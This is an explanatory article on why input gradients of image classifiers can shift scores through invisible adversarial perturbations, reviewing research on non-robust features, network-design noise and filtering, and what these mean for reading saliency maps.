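# Why image classifiers' input gradients change the score without visibly changing the picture, and what this means for saliency maps

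## How a change nobody can see moves a classifier's score

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a picture as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "panda" or "ostrich". Each number gives the brightness of one pixel in one colour channel. The raw score for a class is called its logit. The final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

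A large network has millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why it classified a particular photograph as a panda. One of the oldest ways to look for an answer is to compute the input gradient, the list of rates at which a logit would rise or fall as each pixel value changes. This takes a single backward pass through the network for each picture. A heat map of these rates, bright where they are large, is the simplest kind of saliency map, an image that marks the pixels said to matter to the classifier's output.

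The gradient also shows how to change the score. Shifting every pixel value slightly, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, can change the logit a lot while the picture looks the same. This is awkward for saliency maps because their bright pixels are the ones the score is most sensitive to, yet shifting all of them in this way doesn't make the picture look more or less like a panda. How much this counts against the maps depends on why it happens, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

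### Gradients as explanations

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient to explain a single decision. The method computes how fast the model's probability for a class changes with each input. A large positive entry means that a small increase in that input would make the class more probable, and a large negative entry means it would make the class less probable. One of the paper's data sets described 150 iris flowers by four measurements each, few enough for a botanist to check the result against the plants. The gradients identified petal length and petal width, taken together, as the features that best separated the species.

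Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to photographs in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one picture a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradient at that picture. To draw the map, they gave each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its red, green and blue values.

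They used logits rather than probabilities. In a companion experiment, which searched for an image that would score highly for a class, they had noticed that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Baehrens and colleagues had already pointed out that a probability's gradient also vanishes where the probability is flat, for instance stuck at one, and then can't help explain the classification.

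Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and they had some evidence. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With five guesses per image, they missed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner, whose system had learned from human-drawn boxes, missed on 29.9%. The result is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, and it suggests that large gradients are concentrated roughly where the object is. It is weaker evidence about individual pixels, because a colour-segmentation routine grew the final regions outward from the brightest 5% of each map.

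### Adversarial perturbations

Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the bright pixels in their maps as those that need to change least to affect the score most. This is close to a method for fooling the classifier, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published such a method in the same month, December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. It searches for the smallest change to a picture that will make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and it succeeded on every image they tried. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

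Szegedy and colleagues called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and the small change is called an adversarial perturbation. Random changes caused far fewer errors. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06, made for that network, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Their tentative explanation was that adversarial examples are rare pockets in the space of images, scattered densely like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected this within a year. They replaced the search with the fast gradient sign method, a single step that takes little compute. The method computes a gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction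 of the corresponding sign. A step no bigger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record changed the class assigned to a photograph of a panda. When they started from a handwritten digit and varied ε, they found long, unbroken ranges of ε that produced misclassified images, which is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets.

In its simplest case, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trains a logistic regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, to tell 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of test digits before a sign step of 0.25 and 99% after it, although people can still read the digits. A linear model's input gradient is its weights, so it is easy to see and compute, but to a person the pattern of signs looks unrelated to 3s and 7s. The gap between score and appearance therefore does not require a deep network.

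Researchers have since proposed many attacks, defences and explanations. Theorists are still working on why two pictures that look identical can receive different labels, as in the 2026 paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic behind the sign step is short. Let x be the picture, written as a list of n values, f(x) the logit of some class, g the input gradient at x, and δ a small change to the picture. Then

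f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ stands for g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. Suppose each value may move by at most ε. The best one can do is to move every value by the full ε, upward where its rate is positive and downward where it is negative. Each term of the sum then equals ε|gᵢ|, none of them cancel, and

largest change in the logit ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction for each value. The terms have the same sizes as before, but about half are negative. They average out to zero, and what typically remains (the standard deviation of the sum) is

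typical random change ≈ ε × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²),

that is, ε times the Euclidean length of g.

ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1, the average |gᵢ| is 0.01, the entries of g follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and each value moves by 1/255, one step of an 8-bit image. The aligned change then moves the logit by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. The random change typically moves it by the Euclidean length of g, about 4.9, divided by 255, or about 0.02. If the other logits do not change, a rise of 5.9 multiplies the odds of the class against any rival by roughly 365, while a rise of 0.02 multiplies them by 1.02. The average of 0.01 is illustrative, and a real network's may be larger or smaller. The aligned change moves the logit about 310 times as far as the random one, and this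 ratio does not depend on the average.

That ratio depends on the number of inputs, n. It is at most √n, and about 0.8 × √n for Gaussian entries. For the iris flowers, which have four measurements each, an aligned change could move the score at most twice as much as a typical random one. For a photograph, the factor is in the hundreds, so intuitions from small tables of data apply poorly to images. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains other signals of much greater amplitude.

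*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares how large random noise and adversarial changes must be to alter a classifier's label. It proves that if the boundary between the classes is nearly flat, the noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change, where d is the number of inputs. For ImageNet classifiers, √d is about 400. In the paper's demonstration, random noise strong enough to change a cauliflower's label to "artichoke" is clearly visible, while the adversarial change is invisible.

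They also studied the cases in between, where the attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions. The smallest successful change then grows by a factor of √(d/m), so with one direction in a hundred available, it is only ten times the minimum. On two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 test images each, the measured sizes averaged within 4% of this formula. Even a small random share of the directions therefore contains successful changes that may be too faint to notice, so the attacker doesn't need to find one exact direction.

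As images get larger, the effect grows as √n, because the usual way of setting a network's initial weights makes the individual |gᵢ| shrink as 1/√n. Goodfellow and colleagues had supposed that it grows in proportion to n, which would be true if the average |gᵢ| stayed the same. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this. The paper proved the √n result for untrained networks, then checked trained ones by enlarging photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side, copying neighbouring pixels to fill the space. The enlarged pictures held no new information, but the summed gradient still grew with √n and the networks became easier to fool. Stronger training against perturbations flattened the growth.

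### Where the estimate holds

In general, the formula f(x) + g·δ is exact only for infinitesimal changes. Over a longer step the gradient can change, and the estimate can be far off. For a step of sixteen brightness levels, the formula would give a rise of 94 in the example above, which is too large to expect in practice. Many networks consist of linear pieces, so the estimate is exact until the step crosses into the next piece. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits of one digit against ε and found them "conspicuously piecewise linear". An attacker who wants to go further can take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

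The estimate works well for steps this small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and attacked them with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than one brightness level. The average size of a network's gradient predicted almost exactly how often the attacks succeeded, regardless of the training method. Their networks and images were small, so this is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the exact numbers in a large model.

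They measured the gradient of the loss, as did Goodfellow and colleagues in the sign method. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Its gradient equals the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, minus the gradient of the correct class's logit. When the classifier is nearly certain and right, these terms almost cancel, so the loss gradient can be close to zero even when the logit gradient is large. This doesn't affect the sign method, which discards the sizes of the gradient's components. A saliency map shows those sizes, so it matters which gradient the map uses.

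People also easily confuse spatial high frequency in a gradient with variation in the gradient across inputs. Gradient maps often look grainy because neighbouring pixels have opposite signs, as in a checkerboard, and this fine detail is spatial high frequency. Variation across inputs is how quickly the gradient changes when the picture changes slightly. Either can occur without the other. A linear model with checkerboard weights has a finely detailed gradient that is the same for every picture. If a model's score instead swings up and down with average brightness, its gradient is uniform across the picture but can reverse when the picture becomes a little lighter.

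### Pixel distance and visibility

So far, the size of a change has meant how far pixel values move, which is a poor guide to what people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of rotating or shifting a photograph very slightly, which hardly anyone notices although the distance in pixel values is large. Removing a few important edges is a small change in pixel values but makes the picture look different.

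Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, showed people images of a panda, a macaw and a cat and asked them to strengthen various distortions step by step until they could just see a difference. Each image had 268,203 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. The analysis covers the 42 participants who passed the attention checks. On the panda, people noticed scattered dots when the changes added up to 8,928 brightness levels (31 levels on each of 288 values). They didn't notice a sign-gradient pattern until the total reached 1,068,581, about 120 times as much.

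That larger total is only about four levels per value when spread over the whole picture, so the one-level change in the worked example is well below what the typical viewer could detect. An even change was harder still to spot, and people needed nine or ten levels to notice when every value in the panda picture moved towards mid-grey. Position also mattered. On the cat picture, people noticed changes to 288 red values at 37 levels when the values were around the eyes, and at 62 levels when they were scattered. No single formula for pixel distance fits all these results. Participants could also look back at the original picture at any time, which made changes easier to detect than if they had seen only the altered version.

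"Invisible" may be too strong a word for these changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle perturbations influence people somewhat. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks about adversarial images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answer options people were given. Both findings can be true, since a faint change may shift a person's judgement without leading them to the network's label. Even so, the effect on the network is much larger than the effect on people.

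### Three explanations and what hangs on them

Nearly all possible arrays of 150,528 values look like static. Natural images lie near a thin, curved set within the space of these arrays, called the data manifold, and a direction that leads away from it is called off-manifold. Goodfellow and colleagues already suspected that standard networks behave sensibly only near this manifold, which offers one way to think about why an invisible change can move the score. Elliott, Law and Russell point out in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that this idea is hard to test because the manifold has proved extremely difficult to describe for anything more complex than handwritten digits.

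Further evidence comes from adversarial training, in which developers perturb the training images to raise the model's loss and then train the model to label them correctly anyway. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a digit classifier, its error under the sign step fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, about what one would expect from the arithmetic of random steps. A model trained adversarially is called a robust model, and one trained only for accuracy is called a standard model.

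Saliency maps need their own tests, and the best-known pair comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the probability of the class. If the map is good, the probability drops sharply early on, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to a blurred or blank picture. If the map is good, the probability rises early, so the area is large. Both tests can mislead because editing the picture can introduce new evidence for a class. For example, *RISE* notes that a classifier may well label an oval patch on a plain background "balloon".

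Researchers have used tools like these to argue for three explanations of the gap:

- Input gradients pick up real patterns, which do help to predict the class in natural images but which people cannot see.
- Much of the input gradient is noise that comes from the network's design and the way its training went.
- Training pins the gradient down only along the directions in which natural images vary, and leaves it free in off-manifold directions.

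How to read a grainy saliency map depends on where the grain comes from. If the patterns are real, the grain accurately reflects the classifier, and a method that removes it makes the map look better but less accurate. If the grain is noise, averaging it away may reveal what the classifier responds to. If it comes from unused freedom, the map mostly shows how the score would react to changes that no photograph ever undergoes, and the useful part is the component along the manifold. The choice between these explanations matters in practice because attribution methods, the wider family that includes saliency maps, often contradict one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six such methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It concludes that a heat map is meaningful only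 relative to the assumptions behind it. For a gradient map, those include an assumption about where the grain comes from.

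## The view that gradients report real but invisible patterns

A photograph of a cat contains fine textures and faint high-frequency patterns as well as the shapes and colours a person would point to. Some of these patterns are more common in pictures of cats than in other pictures, and training for accuracy alone does not penalise a network for using them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers use many such patterns and that adversarial perturbations work by altering them. On this view, the input gradient looks like noise because people do not perceive the patterns in it.

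Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it is positively correlated with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has changed every image, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A useful, non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small change to an image can make it indicate the wrong class.

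A simple case from the same paper helps explain why such features could dominate a gradient. The two classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the inputs vary independently, each input's weight is its mean divided by its variance.

In a simple example, a classifier has one strong input, with mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and one faint input, with mean ±0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, where the sign of each mean depends on the class. Both inputs are equally good evidence for the class, but their optimal weights are 1 and 100. In a typical member of the positive class, each contributes 1 to a total score of 2. To reverse the decision, the strong input would have to change by more than 2, but the faint one by only a little over 0.02. A gradient map would show the faint input as 100 times brighter, and this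 would be correct, because the best possible classifier is that much more sensitive to it.

### Training on relabelled images

The main experiment in the paper tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, it goes as follows:

1. Train a standard model on the ordinary training images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
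3. Change the image in 100 small steps along the gradient of the loss, so that the model assigns it to the target class. The whole change may have a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which is about two brightness levels per pixel value.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new model from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on untouched photographs with their true labels.

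To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat had the label "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
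|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new model's 43.7% accuracy on the test images is the strongest evidence, because a model that had learned from the visible content of those training images would call an ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, and the new model gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of the test images. The perturbations that pushed cat pictures towards "deer" must therefore have contained something that real pictures of deer also contain. If they had only exploited quirks of the first model, learning those quirks would not have helped the new model classify unaltered photographs.

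The 63.3% is harder to interpret. Gabriel Goh's comment *Robust Feature Leakage* showed that when the labels are random, a perturbation can slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and a new model can learn from that. In the next-class version, the visible features are strongly tied to the wrong label, and a small perturbation can't undo that association.

As a check, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust model instead. Accuracy in the next-class version fell to 5.8%, and the new model gave 65.5% of test images the shifted label, as expected if it had learned from the visible content. They also used CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected separately, and models trained on the two relabelled sets still reached 55% and 44% accuracy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created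 Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

The view also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The better a design then did on ordinary test images, the more often the original perturbations fooled standard models of that design. This makes sense if separately trained networks learn many of the same invisible patterns.

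A companion experiment tried to remove the invisible patterns from the training data. For each training image, the researchers took another random image and adjusted it until a robust model represented the two in nearly the same way. Standard training on the adjusted images produced a model that classified 48% of test images correctly under a weak attack, compared with 4% for standard training on the originals. This result has held up less well, as Crawford and colleagues found that a model trained this way was right only 2.0% of the time under an attack of eight brightness levels, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model.

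### Bugs as well as features

The main objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, one of several published replies. Nakkiran built perturbations that push one network towards a target class while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still give the true label. These perturbations fooled their intended network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for the usual method. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with the new perturbations, the resulting model scored 2.5% on ordinary test images. The model had learned nothing useful from the perturbations, so they appear to be "bugs", or quirks of a single network.

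Nakkiran also gave an example in which no invisible pattern exists. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values run from about −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when a deep network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the weakness came from overfitting.

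Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted these results and said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs would not be enough to make a classifier robust. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer or help a new model, which is what they would expect if perturbations transfer because of useful features.

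They also answered Eric Wallace's suggestion that the second model had merely copied the first. The experiment works when the two models have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. If the second model instead picks up the first one's tendency to use certain features, that is what their hypothesis claims.

The answer is convincing but incomplete, because a reader of saliency maps needs to know how much of a gradient is pattern and how much is bug. The relabelling experiment can't show this. A new model learns from 50,000 perturbed images, so it may pick up a weak pattern common to many of them even if each perturbation is mostly noise. The proportions of pattern and bug also depend on the attack. In Nakkiran's run of the usual method, with changes of up to eight brightness levels per value, the new model gave the true label to 23.7% of test images and the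 shifted label to 40.4%, so the visible content influenced it more than the perturbations did.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks exploit bugs rather than real patterns. For each successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network, they checked whether the perturbation also changed the average output of four other networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted the attack as a bug if this change was very small compared with the usual difference between images of the two classes. With a cut-off of a tenth of that difference, 64% of successful attacks were bugs when each pixel value could move by one brightness level, 15% at five levels and 0.2% at eight.

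This is a problem for the invisible-pattern view of saliency maps, because a gradient describes the effect of extremely small changes, and bugs were most common in the smallest attacks. The evidence is indirect, since a successful attack takes many steps and a saliency map uses a single gradient. Still, it suggests caution in applying results from larger perturbations to the gradient at one picture.

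Bugs, the perturbations built not to transfer, were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues took images perturbed by attacks of sixteen levels and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The classifier then gave the true label again for 86% of the images with bugs, compared with 4.5% of those from an ordinary attack.

### How real the patterns are

A pattern can predict labels without being a meaningful part of the image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks in four ways on images containing mainly non-robust features. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels and included filling in hidden patches and removing noise from images. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that from ordinary images. On CIFAR-10,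 robust features gave at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy with every method. Non-robust features did well when the network was trained with labels but gave only 31% in the worst case.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. That may be right, but it doesn't make a gradient map of a classifier trained on labels less accurate, because a faithful explanation should include any shortcut the classifier uses.

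Alternatively, the patterns may partly be mixtures of things people would recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small, meaningless-looking patterns entangled with robust ones, and that these features may be easier to interpret than perturbations suggest.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look instead at how networks store features. Superposition means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that they overlap. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, explaining that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer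 to pack in. On artificial data where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those.

### Which frequencies classifiers use

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low spatial frequencies (broad changes in brightness) to high ones (fine detail). People have trouble seeing the finest and faintest patterns, so high frequencies are an obvious place to look for invisible ones.

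Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, removed the low frequencies from ImageNet pictures, then trained and tested a network on what was left. It reached about 50% accuracy on a task with 1,000 classes, although the pictures looked almost blank until amplified. Networks given only low frequencies still scored above 30% when the pictures looked like blobs of colour. The first result shows that high frequencies contain plenty of information about the class. It doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier uses that information, because the network never saw complete pictures in training.

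In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues tested models trained on complete pictures. They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always at the same strength, and recorded each model's error rate. The standard model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model made far fewer errors at high frequencies and slightly more at the lowest. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) notes that Tsuzuku and Sato also found this pattern in 2019.

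By the formula from the previous section, a small wave δ changes a logit by about g·δ, which measures how much of that wave the gradient g contains. A model that is sensitive to fine waves therefore has a finely detailed gradient, and its saliency map looks grainy. The waves in the experiment were much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation, so the results are only a rough guide to the gradient.

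Invisible patterns can include low frequencies as well as high ones. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations made for the standard model were spread fairly evenly across frequencies. They look high-frequency only by comparison with natural images, whose energy is mostly in the low frequencies. Blurring or compressing a picture is a poor defence because an attacker can find successful changes at lower frequencies too. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained model had a spectrum much closer to that of natural images.

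Relying more on low frequencies also has drawbacks. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training cut accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 86% to 55%. People cope well with fog and low contrast, so a robust model's vision is not simply more human-like.

### The inputs a network assigns to a class

The experiments described so far start from photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the whole space of possible images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random static, follow the gradient of the class's log-probability, and stop when the probability passes the threshold.

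They then measure how many directions the samples spread into. One of their two measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

One measure of dimension equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction. The other estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, and for networks it gives only a lower bound.

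The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 model, and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard model and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave similar results, even for a caption of random letters. Most of the samples look like static to a person.

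Salvatore and colleagues propose this as the reason adversarial examples exist: if the set for "cat" spreads through nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to it. They support the idea with a simplified calculation in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with effective radius R, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is about

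(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

As d approaches D, the first term disappears. With values chosen to resemble a CIFAR-10 network, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ones that were more accurate under attack had lower-dimensional sets, and random static had to move further to reach them. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of roughly 250, about 25 times that of photographs.

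Part of this correlation may come from the method. The samples start as static, which already varies in every direction, so if a tiny change is enough to make a network classify static as a cat, its samples will be almost as varied as the static. A high participation ratio would then partly reflect how easily small changes move the network's score. The basic finding doesn't depend on this, since the networks confidently assign a huge variety of static to ordinary classes.

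The robust networks' sets also varied along different directions from natural images. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions that cover 90% of the variance in photographs of a class with the same number of main directions from the network's samples. The overlap was about what chance would give for standard models and only slightly higher for the most robust models. A few samples from those models did look like dogs, deer or horses, and they came from the classes with the lowest-dimensional sets.

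Salvatore and colleagues see a problem for the account of Ilyas and colleagues, which suggests that robust models should only ignore certain features, whereas they seem to shrink the whole set. The two studies may be less opposed than they seem, since patterns that help with real photographs could also make a network confident about static. But training doesn't reward any particular response to static, so the 2026 measurements fit at least as well with the idea that gradients are unconstrained by training in directions in which natural images never vary.

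### What a noisy map could mean

If this view is right, a grainy saliency map may accurately reflect a model that uses different evidence from people, and methods that make the map look more natural can hide features the model depends on. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture. Ross and Doshi-Velez also warned that smoothing may hide real sensitivity. Ilyas and colleagues argue that an explanation of a standard model can't be both faithful and meaningful to people while the model relies on non-robust features, so the model has to be trained differently.

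An accurate map may still be of little use to a person. The usual heat map discards the gradient's signs, so a checkerboard pattern and a uniform patch can look the same, and a viewer may be unable to recover the pattern even if it is real.

Someone looking at the grain also can't tell whether it reflects a pattern in the data or a quirk of one network. Comparing gradients from several networks trained from different random starting weights would help, because patterns in the data should recur and most quirks should not. But artefacts of a design the networks share would recur too, such as those from pooling layers, which shrink the image as it passes through the network.

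## The view that much of the gradient is noise from the network's design and training

Apart from rounding, an input gradient gives the exact rate at which the logit changes with each pixel value. Researchers who call it noisy mean that these rates depend heavily on things unrelated to the content of pictures, such as how the network shrinks the image between layers or the random weights it started with. If they are right, much of the grain in a saliency map has little to do with what the classifier has learned about pandas, so removing it would lose little.

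### Pooling, strides and checkerboards

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters across a grid of values to produce the grid for the next layer. The grid shrinks along the way, from 224 positions a side to 7 in a typical ImageNet classifier. Designers shrink it in two main ways. Max-pooling divides the grid into small windows, often two by two, and keeps only the largest value in each. Striding moves a filter two or more positions at a time, so it produces fewer values.

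The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse, so at each of these points it spreads a small grid of rates over a larger one. If a max-pooling window contains the values 0.90, 0.89, 0.40 and 0.10, only the first affects the result, so it receives the whole rate and the others receive zero. If the second value rose by 0.02, it would receive the whole rate instead. Average-pooling, which replaces each window with its mean, gives each of the four positions a quarter of the rate.

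Striding also makes the gradient uneven. A filter three positions wide that moves two at a time covers every second position twice and the rest once. In two dimensions, it covers some positions four times, some twice and some once. The backward pass adds up the contributions from every placement of the filter, so positions covered more often tend to receive larger gradient values, in a pattern that repeats every two positions.

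In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns in ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network. Near the output, the gradient had no strong fine pattern, but checkerboards appeared after the backward pass went through a max-pooling layer. When they replaced the max-pooling and the strided filters with average-pooling, the checkerboards faded and the gradient had less fine detail at every layer, though some remained. VGG16, an older network, gave similar results. Moving VGG16's pooling window one position at a time also reduced the fine detail, while increasing the step from two positions to four made little difference.

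In the same measurements on networks with random weights, an untrained ResNet50 had almost as much fine detail in its gradient, layer by layer, as a trained one. The untrained network had learned nothing about images, so the checkerboards in its gradient can't be patterns that help to identify a class.

This is good evidence that a network's design alone can make its gradient grainy. It is weaker evidence that the grain in a trained network is meaningless, because the comparison measures only the amount of fine detail, and a useful texture can have the same spectrum as noise. The checkerboard in a trained network's gradient also correctly reflects the classifier's behaviour, since the logit responds more to some pixels than to their neighbours.

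### Filtering out the fine detail

The study's larger aim was to find out why gradient-based maps score worse than maps from methods such as *RISE*, which don't use the gradient and only record how the output changes when parts of the picture are hidden. Muzellec and colleagues averaged the spectra of maps for 1,000 images and found that the gradient-based maps had more fine detail. The gradient-based maps also scored lower on faithfulness, which the paper defines as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

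To find out whether the fine detail matters, they tested how well the gradient g predicts the network's output after a small step δ, using the formula f(x) + g·δ. They measured the error with the full gradient, then with more and more fine detail removed from it. Even when only the coarsest detail was left, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. It was much larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy of itself. They concluded that the fine detail is uninformative and can be treated as noise.

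That conclusion depends on the steps tested. The product g·δ is a sum over frequencies, so removing a frequency from g changes the product only if δ also contains that frequency. A sign step along a grainy gradient is full of fine detail, so the filtered gradient would miss much of the change in score. The gradient's fine detail therefore describes how the classifier behaves, as the wave experiment of Yin and colleagues also suggests, even if it matters little for coarser changes.

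Muzellec and colleagues then built a filter, FORGrad, that removes all frequencies in the gradient above a cut-off. They applied it to plain gradient maps and to other methods, including SmoothGrad. They tested it on ResNet50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and ViT (a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and has no max-pooling).

| Network and map | Faithfulness, unfiltered | Faithfulness, filtered |
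|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| ResNet50, SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| ConvNeXt, plain gradient | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| ConvNeXt, SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| ViT, plain gradient | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ViT, SmoothGrad | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On ResNet50, *RISE* still did best, with 0.41, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered gradient took less than one second. The plain gradient gained only a little on ViT, as expected if pooling causes much of the problem.

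There is reason to discount the gains, because Muzellec and colleagues tuned the filter to increase the same score they reported. For each network and method, they tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 images and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness. They reported results on 1,280 different images, so the gains aren't due to a lucky set of pictures. But leaving the gradient unfiltered was one of the options, so the score was unlikely to fall.

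μFidelity, a measure Muzellec and colleagues had not tuned for, hardly changed. It tests whether hiding random sets of pixels lowers the score more when those sets have more attribution. On ResNet50, it went from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. Muzellec and colleagues argue that μFidelity is higher for maps with fine detail, and they have some evidence, because meaningless maps of scattered dots scored 0.31 on it and meaningless smooth blobs only 0.14. Both kinds of map scored close to zero on faithfulness, so smoothness alone does not raise the faithfulness score.

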